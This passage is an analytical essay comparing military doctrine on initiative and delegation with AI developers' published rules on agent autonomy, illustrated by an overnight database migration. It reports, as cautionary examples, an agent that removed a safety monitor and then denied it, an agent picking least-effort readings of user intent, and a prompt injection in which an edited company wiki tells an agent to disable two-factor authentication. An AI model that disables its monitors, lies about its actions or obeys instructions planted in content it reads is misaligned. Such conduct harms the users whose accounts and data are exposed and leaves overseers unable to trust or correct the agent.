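3. Before seeing what the agent does, the user writes down his or her own choice, any others that would be acceptable, and any that would not.
4. The agent meets each surprise many times, sometimes with the purpose left out of the brief.
5. The user and a colleague who knows the work judge the agent's choices separately, without knowing which version of the brief the agent had.

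Step 3 addresses Stewart's objection by accepting several right answers. The runs that omit the purpose provide the comparison group that Shattuck lacked, and the colleague's judgements show how far two informed people agree. Sample size is also less of a problem, because an agent can repeat the same night hundreds of times, while few battalions can spare two weeks for a study more than once.

For the agent that is moving customer records overnight, the testers could block the task by making the new database refuse all further records at 1 a.m. The user would probably want the agent to put the old database back into use and leave a report, and would not want it to store the records on another company's server. For the early finish, the testers could let the copying end at midnight, which would leave the agent with seven hours to spare and access to both databases. It could compare more of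 the copies with the originals, which the user would welcome, or tidy up by deleting the old records, which the brief forbids.

Coincidences need a different check. Shattuck caught them by listening to officers think aloud, but an agent's written reasoning may not show what drove its choice. It would be safer to change the purpose and keep the task the same. If the old database were going to shut down for good at 7 a.m., the agent should try much harder to finish that night. An agent that behaves identically in both cases is not using the purpose, even if it happens to be right in one of them. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) formalizes a version of this idea for single answers. By its definition, a model understands the user's intent if its spread of responses stays the same when the request is reworded and changes when the intent changes.

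Users are an inconsistent standard, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people working with an agent changed their minds partway through, disagreed about what was good enough and had preferences they had not thought to mention. The agent tended to assume whatever required least effort. When it looked up ticket prices for a children's museum in Seattle, it assumed the user lived in Washington State. For the city's aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box, it assumed the user did not. A tester should therefore ask the user the same question again a week later to see how often the user's own answers agree, because an agent can hardly be expected to match them more often than that.

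No known published test uses this whole design, though several come close. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked computer tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84 per cent) but handled only 26 (41 per cent) correctly. Correct handling meant inventing nothing, formally abandoning the task and giving the right reason.

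The correct response in that experiment was set in advance and was always to stop and report. Shattuck's blocked companies could still do something useful for their commander, so an officer who simply stopped might well have failed. Rewarding an agent only for stopping can also make it worse at tasks it could complete. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the prompts and software around the model to reward stopping on blocked tasks, it did far better on the tasks they had used for tuning. But on new customer-service tasks, it handled blocked ones no better than before, and its success on feasible ones fell from 59 to 28 per cent.

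*JarvisBench* (2026) tests agents at the right time, after work has begun. It searched 2,038 candidate tasks for ones in which an important decision that belongs to the user appears only once the agent is working. But it chose tasks that a short intervention by the user could improve, so it is better suited to measuring the value of the user's help than to testing whether an agent can predict what the user would have wanted.

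A US military research programme has gone furthest in using a person's own choices as the standard. DARPA's (2022) plan for it said that human and computer decision-makers would face the same medical emergencies, and that one of the computer systems would know the priorities of key human decision-makers. For *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues assessed the priorities of 64 military medical staff, such as how far each favoured casualties from their own unit. They then showed each person decisions by AI systems that matched these priorities more or less closely. When choosing which system to hand decisions to, participants picked the matched one over an unadjusted one 85 per cent of the time. Participants also trusted closely matched systems more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22.

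These systems worked from a profile of the person's priorities and did not have to interpret a written intent after a plan had failed. None of these experiments included the other half of Shattuck's design, in which the task goes better than expected and the subordinate has to decide how to use the spare time.

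## When to depart from orders without asking

When a plan breaks down, a subordinate who understands the commander's intent still has to decide whether to act on it or ask first. The U.S. Army calls acting on it disciplined initiative, and makes it a duty when subordinates have no orders, when their orders no longer apply, or when a threat or an opportunity appears. The companies that build AI agents have also published rules for this decision, but theirs lean towards asking.

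### The U.S. Army's rule

The Army spreads its rule over several paragraphs of the 2019 manual, but the rule works as a sequence:

1. Follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. The enemy may have done something unforeseen, a more serious threat may have appeared, or a chance may have come up that is better than the original plan.
2. Ask whether the new action would further the higher commander's intent.
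3. Ask whether its benefits outweigh the risk of putting the wider operation out of step.
4. If there is time, tell the commander what has changed and recommend a course of action.
5. If the commander is out of reach, or the chance will pass too soon, depart from the orders. When in doubt about whether to call or act on a fleeting chance, act, as long as the action stays within the intent.
6. Report the new situation as soon as possible.

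Suppose the company sent to capture a bridge finds it destroyed, and a scout reports a ford two miles upstream in the neighbouring company's area. Taking the ford would serve the intent, because the brigade could still cross. But the brigade's artillery may be about to shell that bank, and its fuel trucks are heading for the old site. If the radio works, the company commander should call and propose the ford, so that the brigade can hold its fire and redirect the trucks. If the radio is dead and enemy troops are moving towards the ford, the company should go there at once and send a messenger.

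Step 3 is the hardest for a subordinate to carry out alone because it depends on what everyone else is doing. The call in step 4 lets the commander judge what the change means for other units and start moving support, as well as give permission. At Sedan in 1940, the German officer who advanced at night without orders left his superiors to find the tanks his men then needed.

The preference for action in step 5 goes back at least to the Army's 1941 field manual, which warned everyone from the highest commander to the lowest private that "inaction and neglect of opportunities" would bring more severe censure than an error of judgement. The current manual illustrates initiative with the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever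 enemy positions they found, rather than spending hours trying to regroup. The most exaggerated German reports put the number of paratroopers at ten times the true figure.

Sicily is an easy case for the rule. The paratroopers could not reach their commanders, their plan had already failed, and almost any attack on the enemy's rear served the purpose of protecting the landings. The rule is harder to apply when soldiers can reach their commander, or when other units are relying on the original plan.

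The Army's rule also has a gap. Its instruction to act when in doubt applies only to doubt about whether to call. It doesn't authorize officers to act when they doubt that the action falls within the intent, and it doesn't help those who have misread the intent and feel no doubt. Shattuck's results suggest that officers who followed the rule confidently would still surprise their commanders quite often.

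### Announcing an action and proceeding unless stopped

There is a middle course between asking permission and acting alone. The Army wants subordinates, wherever possible, to report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander specifically forbids it. The US Navy abbreviates such messages as UNODIR, for "unless otherwise directed".

Unlike a request, an announcement lets work continue unless the commander objects. With announcements, a commander who would approve nineteen of twenty proposals has to send only one reply instead of twenty. The commander still has to read all twenty, though, and will stop reading them carefully if there are too many.

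David Marquet, who commanded the nuclear submarine USS Santa Fe from 1999, used a more cautious version. His officers stopped asking for permission and began their proposals with "I intend to", followed by their reasons, and he normally answered "Very well". This left the thinking to the officers, while his reply confirmed that he had heard them. The practice suits a submarine, where the captain is usually nearby.

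Silence is good evidence of consent only if the superior has received the message, understood it and had time to object. A message sent two minutes before the action is merely a notification. If an AI agent is working overnight, silence at 3 a.m. probably means that the user is asleep. The agent could still announce and take a step that is easy to reverse, such as pausing the job until morning. For an irreversible step, such as permanently deleting files, the agent should say that it will not act unless the user tells it to.

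### Waldron and McClusky at Midway

The Battle of Midway is a good test of the Army's rule, because two American naval officers departed from the plan on the same morning with very different results. On June 4, 1942, the carriers Hornet, Enterprise and Yorktown sent aircraft against four Japanese carriers north-west of Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz had told the commanders of the American force to accept "calculated risk", meaning that they should not expose their ships to a superior enemy without a good prospect of doing greater damage in return.

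Lieutenant Commander John Waldron led the Hornet's torpedo squadron of 15 slow, outdated aircraft. He thought that the course chosen for the Hornet's planes would miss the Japanese and argued for one further to the south-west. The ship's captain, Marc Mitscher, and the air group's commander, Stanhope Ring, overruled him. Once in the air, Waldron argued again by radio, and Ring told him to stay with the formation. Waldron turned away and took his squadron almost straight to the enemy. (The exact words of the quarrel are uncertain, since the record rests largely on what other airmen remembered hearing.)

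Waldron was right about where the carriers were. He attacked at about 9:20 without fighters to protect him or dive-bombers to divide the defence. The Japanese shot down all 15 of his aircraft, 29 of the 30 men died, and no torpedo hit. The rest of the Hornet's air group did not find the carriers that morning.

Lieutenant Commander Wade McClusky commanded the Enterprise's air group and led its two squadrons of dive-bombers, about 30 aircraft. At about the time Waldron attacked, McClusky reached the place where he expected to find the Japanese, but they had turned north-east and the sea was empty. His planes had used a lot of fuel, and the safe choice was to go home. He reasoned that the enemy could not have got past him towards Midway, so he flew on for 35 miles and then turned north-west, planning to turn back towards the American carriers at 10:00. At 9:55 he saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying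 north-east, guessed it was catching up with the main force, and followed its heading.

McClusky's dive-bombers found the carriers and attacked at about 10:22. They wrecked Kaga and Akagi, while aircraft from Yorktown hit Soryu. Nimitz later called the decision to keep searching one of the most important of the battle. Several of McClusky's planes ran out of fuel on the way back and ditched in the sea.

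It would be easy to conclude that McClusky used his initiative well and Waldron badly, but that is mostly a judgement on the results. The 2019 rule gives better grounds for separating them, even though neither man had heard of it:

| | Waldron | McClusky |
|---|---|---|
| Had the situation changed? | No. He thought the course was wrong before take-off | Yes. The enemy was not where the plan put them |
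| Did the action serve the intent? | Yes | Yes |
| What did it do to coordination? | It took the torpedo planes away from their fighters and dive-bombers | It kept both dive-bomber squadrons together |
| Could he ask? | He did, and his superior refused | Not without breaking radio silence, and his ship knew no more than he did |

The first and last rows count against Waldron. Disciplined initiative begins when circumstances change and an order no longer fits them, and it lets a subordinate go ahead unless the commander says no. Waldron judged the existing facts better than his commander did, but he had no new ones, and his commander had said no. If an army let subordinates overrule their superiors whenever they felt sure, it would also have to let those who were sure but wrong do so.

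Still, obeying would have taken Waldron's squadron away from the battle. The third row also counts against him less than it seems to, because the aircraft he left behind were flying in the wrong direction and could not have helped him. Coordination might not have saved his squadron either, because the torpedo squadrons from the other two carriers also lost most of their planes, even though Yorktown's had a small fighter escort. His attack probably helped a little by forcing the Japanese carriers to swerve and keep fighters in the air, which made it harder for them to prepare a strike. But it came an hour before the dive-bombers arrived, so it did little to clear their path. It would have been best if Ring had listened, because dozens of dive-bombers would then have reached the Japanese together with Waldron's torpedo planes.

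McClusky was also lucky. He met the destroyer five minutes before the end of the leg he had allowed himself, and without it he might well have lost many aircraft for nothing. The Army distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome, and tells commanders to avoid gambling. McClusky's search was a risk rather than a gamble, but only narrowly. He had reason to think the enemy lay in one direction, the target was worth far more than 30 aircraft, and he set a time to reconsider.

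McClusky's attack showed why uncoordinated departures are dangerous even among capable people. The leading squadron normally took the more distant carrier and the second squadron the nearer one. McClusky, whose background was in fighters, dived on the nearer carrier with the leading squadron, and most of the second squadron followed its own instructions and dived on the same ship. Akagi, the more distant carrier, escaped serious damage until Lieutenant Richard Best noticed the mistake, pulled out with two other planes and hit it. Best's correction is a better example of disciplined initiative than either of the famous decisions, because the plan had visibly failed, he had seconds to act, and everyone above him would have wanted Akagi sunk.

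### What AI developers tell their agents to do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow its document, so these documents are evidence of what the companies want rather than of how agents behave in practice.

The most detailed rule is in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec*. It requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy, including which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (including money spent and data used), and when the agent has to pause. A product's design can settle this in advance, or the agent can propose a scope and ask the user to confirm it. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit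 of 24 hours to make the bookings. This resembles a confirmation brief, except that the agent is also asking for the limits of its authority.

The agent may change its methods freely within the scope, but OpenAI allows "no exceptions" for acting outside it, even when the action seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent cannot finish the job within the scope, or could do much better with a wider one, it must tell the user and seek approval. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out the agent must stop until somebody confirms a new scope. Under mission command, by contrast, a company that has lost contact with its battalion is supposed to carry on towards the intent.

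OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This reasoning resembles Moltke's, but the new edition did not adopt his conclusion that subordinates should act on their own judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new text, a model that sees an opportunity the user might want should check with the user. The Army treats a "golden opportunity" as one of the main reasons to depart from a plan, so the two sets of rules give nearly opposite advice about such opportunities when time is short.

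The new edition also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and from acting on its prediction of what a user would decide after more thought. The model may raise the point, but the user has to decide, which would have ruled out Waldron's choice.

Anthropic puts more weight on judgement. Explaining the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company argues that models need to apply broad principles in new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But an agent on a long job will run into failed tests, refused permissions and confirmation steps that cause delay. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard does not apply, and prefers that it report plainly that it cannot do the task as specified.

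Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in draft in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The draft is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

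The Microsoft and Army rules conflict less than they first seem to, because working around an obstacle is different from working around a rule. A soldier who finds the bridge down may use a ford instead, but the Army, too, forbids shelling a hospital to reach it. An agent cannot always tell from an instruction whether it is a rule. "Use the export tool" may be a suggestion about method, or it may be there because a lawyer insisted on it.

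None of the companies wants an agent that asks about everything. The 2025 Spec tells the model to assume that users want what a reasonable person would want and to avoid trivial questions. It warns that if the scope is so narrow that the user has to confirm every small step, the user could learn to approve everything automatically. That is a safety problem because one of the later requests may be important. For larger uncertainties, the model should look for an action acceptable under each plausible reading of the request. If the user's goals are unclear and the model is acting in the world, it should "err on the side of caution" and minimize irreversible harm.

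Anthropic's guidance comes closest to announcing and proceeding. The constitution says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, so it suggests that Claude find a way to put the question to someone, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep doing useful work in the meantime. But if the doubt is about the scope of the task itself, Claude should lean towards pausing and confirming with the user, according to ConductAtlas' *Agentic Task Minimal Footprint Principle*, a summary of part of the technical report on the model Claude Sonnet 5.

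**When nobody can undo the action.** All this guidance becomes stricter before a permanent step. Under the 2025 Spec, the agent should first back up the current state, try a dry run, and record what it did and how to reverse it. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, the agent should offer to archive them instead. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the newer edition, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The standing permission to pay bills is not enough in that case, because new bank details are a common sign of fraud and the money may be impossible to recover.

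Anthropic reasons that the moment just before a destructive action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also wants agents to look for problems and raise concerns early, while the user is still awake. Similarly, a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to begin it, because stopping halfway may be worse than either finishing or never starting.

In the October 2026 edition of the Spec, OpenAI moved one of these defaults, its guidance on side effects, from the "root" level, which no one outside the company can override, to the "user" level, which users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may have little effect because users could already widen an agent's scope. It makes the Spec slightly more like the Army's system, in which a superior decides how much risk a subordinate may take.

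### Why the defaults differ

The Army tells subordinates to act when they are unsure about an opportunity that may soon pass, whereas the AI developers tell agents to ask when they are unsure about a high-stakes step. Much of this difference comes from how much harm each expects a delay to cause.

A simple calculation shows how. Let *p* be the chance that the superior would object to the action. Let *G* be what acting now gains over waiting if the superior would approve, and *L* what it loses if the superior would object. Acting first is better on average when

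(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a missed opportunity in battle does about as much harm as a mistaken attack, *G* equals *L*, and the subordinate should act whenever approval is more likely than not, which is close to the Army's rule. If an agent could save $500 by deleting some files tonight, but a wrong deletion would cost $200,000, it should act only if the chance of an objection is below about 0.25 per cent. No agent can claim to know its user's wishes that precisely, so it should ask. For an action that takes a minute to reverse, *L* might be $5, and the agent should nearly always go ahead.

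On this view, the military and AI rules apply the same reasoning to different circumstances. Enemies exploit delay, and inaction is seldom safe in battle. A database usually changes little overnight, and OpenAI can reasonably tell a model to default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict. By the same reasoning, each default will sometimes be wrong. A staff officer planning next month's supplies doesn't need to act while in doubt, and an agent that discovers a theft in progress may do a lot of harm by waiting.

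OpenAI's rule against leaving the scope applies even when waiting has serious consequences, so differences in consequences are only part of the explanation. The developers also have reasons to distrust an agent's own estimate of *p*.

One risk of letting an agent depart from its orders is that other people can manipulate what it sees. An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and some contain instructions meant to hijack it. In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker edits a company's internal wiki to instruct the agent to turn off two-factor authentication. If agents could leave their scope whenever it seemed necessary, attackers would only have to make it seem necessary. Armies face deception too, but an enemy can rarely write directly into the reports a company commander receives.

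Anthropic gives further reasons in the constitution. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, cannot always check who it is dealing with, and may have no colleague to consult. All copies of a model also share the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so they tend to make the same mistakes. A lieutenant who misjudges a river crossing harms one unit, but a model that wrongly decides a certain warning justifies using someone else's server may do so at thousands of businesses in the same week.

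The agent's motives are another worry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The Army's rule depends on an honest report afterwards, so it loses much of its value if the subordinate may lie. That risk is one reason to accept a rule that is sometimes too strict. Anthropic's *Being Broadly Safe*, the constitution's chapter on oversight, asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human checks on it, such as an instruction to stop. Anthropic does not ask for blind obedience, so Claude can still object or decline to take part.

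Accountability also differs. An officer who departs from orders without good reason can lose a command or face a court martial. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* argues that Anthropic gives Claude a professional's discretion without the licence, liability or personal consequences that make a professional trustworthy. This objection has some force against Anthropic's general reliance on judgement, but less against its rules for permanent actions, which return the decision to a person who can be held accountable.

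Developers may have incentives to make agents more cautious than users would like. An agent that deletes a company's records may make the news, while the time lost to a thousand needless questions is spread across many users. The Army of 1941 worried instead that officers would find it safer for their careers to do nothing, so it threatened to censure them for inaction.

### The failed backup

These differences matter for the agent moving a company's customer records overnight. At 11 p.m., before copying anything, it tests the latest backup of the old database and finds the file will not open. The old database still works, but it is now the only copy of the records. The brief does not mention backups.

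Under the Army's rule, the agent first checks whether the plan still fits. The plan does not quite fit, because the brief requires a way back to the old database and a single disk fault could now remove it. Making a new backup would serve the intent, since the user has explained that missing records would be much worse than a few nights' delay. The agent should check that the backup will not slow down other jobs, such as the night's invoices, and message the database manager. If the manager does not answer, the "act if in doubt" rule does not apply, because there is no brief opportunity that waiting would lose. The agent can make the backup if it has the means, and otherwise postpone the move.

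The developers' rules start from what the agent is allowed to use. Making a backup, one of the precautions OpenAI recommends, is within scope if the job came with enough storage. The agent has to ask if it would need more storage or wider permissions.

Changing the facts shows where the two approaches agree:

| What the agent finds | The Army's rule | The AI developers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| The storage assigned to the job has room | Make a new backup, then go on and report | The same |
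| Only another team's server has room, and the agent can log in to it | Ask, and postpone the move if nobody answers | The same |
| Deleting last month's backups would make room | Leave them alone and ask | The same |
| The manager replies, "Go ahead without a backup" | State the risk, then obey | The same |
| Only the other team's server has room, the old database's disk is failing, and nobody answers | Use the server and report | Stay off the server and keep trying to reach someone |

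They differ only in the last row, where a serious loss is close, nobody is available and the remedy is outside the scope. An army officer would be expected to borrow the neighbour's trucks and explain later. An agent following OpenAI's rule would have to limit itself to what it was given. It could still copy the most valuable records to the new database first, in case the disk fails before the rest are across, and try to reach people other than the manager. But it might lose records that an agent willing to exceed its scope would have saved.

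The loss would be a real drawback of the stricter rule. The Army's rule would have a drawback that is harder to see on any one night, because it would put agents in the habit of using any machine they can log in to whenever they judge the danger serious enough, based on error messages that may be wrong or forged. For most companies in 2026, the stricter rule seems the better default, mainly because the user can remove much of its drawback with one sentence in the brief: "If the old database is in danger and nobody answers within fifteen minutes, you may copy it to the archive server."

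## How much freedom to give a subordinate

Telling an agent "you may copy it to the archive server" loosens its limits for one emergency and leaves them in place for the rest of the night. Commanders routinely make such adjustments. The U.S. Army uses the term "level of control" for how tightly a commander directs subordinates during an operation or phase, and it wants commanders to keep reassessing it. They should allow as much freedom as the acceptable risk permits, so a unit may work under tight control in the morning and loose control in the afternoon.

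### Why the level of control varies

A river crossing under fire needs tight control. A brigade may have to move hundreds of vehicles over two floating bridges while its artillery suppresses the enemy. A company that arrives twenty minutes early because its commander saw a gap in the traffic can block the tanks due to cross first. A pursuit needs much less control, because the pursuing units are spread out and seldom get in one another's way, and a company that waits for detailed orders may let the retreating enemy escape. The U.S. Army uses both as examples, though it expects even troops in a tightly controlled operation to deal with problems their orders don't cover.

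The U.S. Army's account of the German campaign of May 1940 describes a similar change of phase. Kleist needed officers to keep to the movement plan on the crowded roads of the Ardennes, and then to push on at the Meuse. Guderian fought Kleist's restrictions throughout. After the crossing he offered to resign in a quarrel over a short pause, and was surprised when Kleist accepted. The Army suggests that Guderian might have had more support then if he had been less difficult during the approach. This reading fits a little awkwardly with the Army's own examples, since the Meuse was a river crossing too. The freedom probably mattered most once the troops were across.

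Besides the need for synchronization, the right amount of freedom depends on training, trust, shared understanding, and legal and ethical ambiguity. Training and trust usually change slowly. A commander who has watched a company do well in three exercises can leave it alone in the fourth, but knows little about a company that joined yesterday. In large-scale combat, the U.S. Army still tells commanders to assume a basic level of trust in newcomers, because units move between commanders too often for more trust to develop. Shared understanding can disappear within hours if the situation changes and nobody passes on the news. Legal and ethical ambiguity is a reason for more control. If soldiers at a roadblock face a crowd with a few armed men in it, their commander may want to decide personally how they respond, or at least settle it in advance.

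Most of these factors have counterparts for AI agents. An agent that has moved twenty smaller databases without trouble should get more freedom than one installed last week, although that record may be less informative if the underlying model has changed since. An agent working alone on a copy of the data needs less control than one of six agents changing the same files. If nobody is sure whether the law lets the company store foreign customers' records on the new server, the agent should ask.

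The factors can conflict, and the Army gives no weights for them. A fast-changing battle calls for more initiative, but a mistake there may also do the most harm. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) argue that the first question should be who understands the situation well enough to decide and can do so in time. That person may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away. Hill and Niemi criticize American doctrine for assuming that commanders should delegate and then considering how. In their account, decisions move up when strategic risk is high, problems are complex, learning is costly, or operations are few. Decisions move down when they must be made fast, communications are poor, many operations are happening at once, or the relevant details are hard to transmit.

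They also question whether speed always favours delegation. Special operations teams on a raid can sometimes isolate their target and then take their time. The Macedonian phalanx, which helped to win one of the ancient world's largest empires, worked only because nobody inside it made independent decisions. Their criticism of the doctrine applies less now than when they wrote, because the U.S. Army's 2019 manual limits decentralized execution to what suits the situation. But the manual's advice on control still begins with giving subordinates the maximum freedom.

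Better communications make it harder to decide how much freedom to give. The Singapore defence ministry's *Balancing Between Operating by Instructions and Operating by Intent* warns that senior commanders who can watch a small unit's mission live may conclude that they no longer need to delegate. Hill and Niemi are less worried, since they think headquarters may sometimes have the better view. But they expect technology to spread knowledge of the facts, not understanding of what the facts mean. Similarly, someone supervising an AI agent can watch four thousand lines of its log scroll past and still not know why the new database is cutting long histories short.

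### Limits, reserved decisions and reports

Commanders set limits through control measures, which regulate what units do without lengthy explanation. The most important is the boundary, a line on the map around the area assigned to a unit. The unit's commander is free to act inside it unless the order adds constraints. A boundary gives freedom as well as restricting it, because a company that knows no other friendly troops should be in its area can move and fire with much less consultation.

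The counterparts for an AI agent are fairly natural. For the agent that is moving customer records overnight, they might look like this:

| In an army | For an AI agent | In the overnight job |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: the area where a unit may operate | Access rights | It can read the old database, write to the new one and switch the website between them |
| Resources: the fuel, ammunition and time assigned to a task | Spending cap | It may spend $200 on computing and must finish by 7 a.m. |
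| Rules of engagement: when soldiers may use force, and against whom | Forbidden actions | It never deletes an old record or contacts a customer |
| Reserved decision: a decision that the commander keeps | Approval | Only the database manager can retire the old database |
| Critical information requirement: something the commander must know to make a decision | Named trigger for a check-in | It messages the manager if more than 1 per cent of the copies differ from the originals |

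The U.S. Army wants soldiers to apply most doctrine with judgement, but it allows no deviation from the laws of war or from the control measures that stop units shooting at one another. Read strictly, this rule would bar the company whose bridge is destroyed from using a ford in its neighbour's area, even with the radio dead and the enemy approaching. But the company also has a duty to depart from orders that no longer fit, which supports using the ford. It can ease the conflict by sending its messenger to the neighbouring company first, and the Army encourages subordinates to settle such matters among themselves.

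Users of AI agents have one advantage over commanders, which is that they can restrict what an agent is able to do. Soldiers can cross a line on a map by mistake or on purpose, but an agent with no password for the invoice system cannot open it unless it finds a way around the restriction. Access rights and spending caps do not rely on the agent's judgement as instructions in the brief do. It makes sense to use access rights to guard against the worst outcomes and leave smaller matters to the brief.

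**Reserved decisions.** Napoleon's victory at Austerlitz on December 2, 1805 shows why commanders keep some decisions for themselves. He deliberately left his right flank weak so that the Austrians and Russians would come down from the Pratzen Heights to attack it. Marshal Soult waited out of sight near the heights with 16,000 men and was impatient to start, but Napoleon held him back. At 8:45 a.m., Napoleon was told that Soult could reach the top in less than twenty minutes, and he decided to wait another quarter of an hour. Soult had taken the heights by 9:30. Meanwhile, according to the U.S. Army, Napoleon kept himself informed about both flanks but did not direct his commanders there.

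Napoleon had a good reason to keep that decision. His marshals on the flanks could see their own fights better than he could, but the right moment depended on how far the enemy had committed itself across the whole field, and reports from both flanks reached him. A user can likewise keep decisions that depend on information the agent lacks. For example, the agent should not choose when to retire the old database if the timing depends on an audit next week that only the manager knows about. Permanent steps are also obvious candidates for the user to decide, however well informed the agent is.

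A reserved decision may have to wait if the person who reserved it is asleep. The U.S. Army has commanders plan their sleep and hand authority to the second in command while they rest. A company running agents overnight could likewise authorize someone who is awake to answer their questions, so they don't all have to wait until morning.

The U.S. Army wants commanders to keep their list of critical information short, tie it to decisions they are likely to face, and change it as the operation goes on. This suggests a way to choose which events should trigger an immediate report from an agent. For each event, the user can ask, "What would I do differently if I heard this at 3 a.m.?" If the answer is nothing, it can wait for the morning report.

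No list covers everything, so the Army also expects subordinates to report exceptional information at once, meaning information that would have been on the list if anyone had foreseen it, such as the unknown account downloading customer records. The Army advises them to report when in doubt.

Reporting to a superior doesn't have to stop the work. On January 17, 1991, the commander of an American corps in Saudi Arabia heard by radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops. Within seconds, two subordinates who had been listening on the same channel radioed him. One had alerted two helicopter battalions that could respond in half an hour, and the other had ordered a unit forward to make contact. The U.S. Army credits training and trust for this speed. It also helped that the report reached everyone who could act on it, which is a reason to send an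 agent's alerts to a team instead of one person.

Placing too many limits on subordinates or requiring too many reports from them does harm. According to the U.S. Army, overly detailed orders make subordinates refer many decisions to their superiors, and excessive requests for information can keep them so busy that they miss an important one. Officers who have to worry over every detail also rarely want to use their initiative.

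### A model of delegation

Economists have a simple model of the same choice. In *On The Theory of Delegation*, Bengt Holmström considered a superior who has to rely on a subordinate with better information and somewhat different aims. As Ball and Gao (2023) explain in *Benefiting from Bias*, the subordinate's knowledge goes to waste unless the superior gives them some freedom, but they will use that freedom partly to pursue their own aims.

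The standard version has one decision, whose right answer lies between 0 and 1, such as what share of the night the agent should spend comparing the copied records with the originals. The right share depends on how messy the records are, which only the agent can see. As far as the user knows, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large does four times the harm. The agent always wants to spend *b* more of the night on checking than the user would, and economists call *b* the agent's bias.

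A user who gives a fixed order should choose the middle, half the night. The average squared distance between 0.5 and a random point from 0 to 1 is 1/12, or about 0.083. A user who leaves the choice to the agent gets an answer that is always off by *b*, at a cost of *b*². Delegating is therefore better when

*b*² < 1/12, or equivalently *b* < 0.29 (approximately).

In a nine-hour night, a bias of 0.29 is more than two and a half hours. An agent could waste that much time on needless checking every night and still do about as well as a fixed order, because the fixed order is sometimes wrong by more than four hours. (The formula lets the agent overrun the end of the night when the records are very messy.)

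The user can do better by combining freedom with a cap. Ball and Gao report Holmström's result that, in this setting, the superior should let the subordinate choose freely within a range. Their formula puts the best cap at 1 − *b*, so a more biased agent gets a lower cap. With *b* = 0.4, the agent may use up to 0.6 of the night for checking. It hits the cap whenever the right share is above 0.2. The right shares from 0.2 to 1 average 0.6, so the cap is the user's own best guess for those cases. Capping reduces the loss from *b*² to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. At *b* = 0.4, the loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.075, which is slightly better than a fixed order. A cap can therefore make it worthwhile to delegate to an agent that the user could not trust with complete freedom.

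Ball and Gao study a subordinate who must make an effort to find the right answer. Giving this subordinate some freedom also encourages that effort, because someone with no say in a decision has little reason to look into it. It can even help to forbid the choice the subordinate would make without looking. For example, if an agent that had not examined the records would always devote about half the night to checking, the user could rule out any share close to half. That would exclude the best choice on nights when half was right. The superior in the model cannot observe the subordinate's effort, but a user seldom needs such a roundabout method, because they can usually check the log to see whether the agent opened the files.

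### Asking for a report instead

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compared delegating a decision with having the subordinate report what it knows and letting the superior decide. It showed that the superior should prefer to delegate unless the difference in aims is large relative to the superior's uncertainty, because a biased subordinate also gives biased reports. For example, an agent biased toward more checking has an incentive to report that the records are messier than they are. The user, knowing this, discounts the report, so the agent has to exaggerate more to get the same result.

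The agent can still give a rough report that the user can believe. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the same uniform model and gives an equation for the point where one message gives way to the next. Using that equation with *b* = 0.1, the agent can credibly say only "low", when the right share is below 0.3, or "high", when it is above. The user responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. At exactly 0.3, the agent would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The average loss is about 0.031, roughly three times the loss of 0.01 under delegation. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the reports carry no information and the user might as well give a fixed order.

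The losses for several sizes of bias are as follows:

| Bias (*b*) | Fixed order | Report, then the user decides | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

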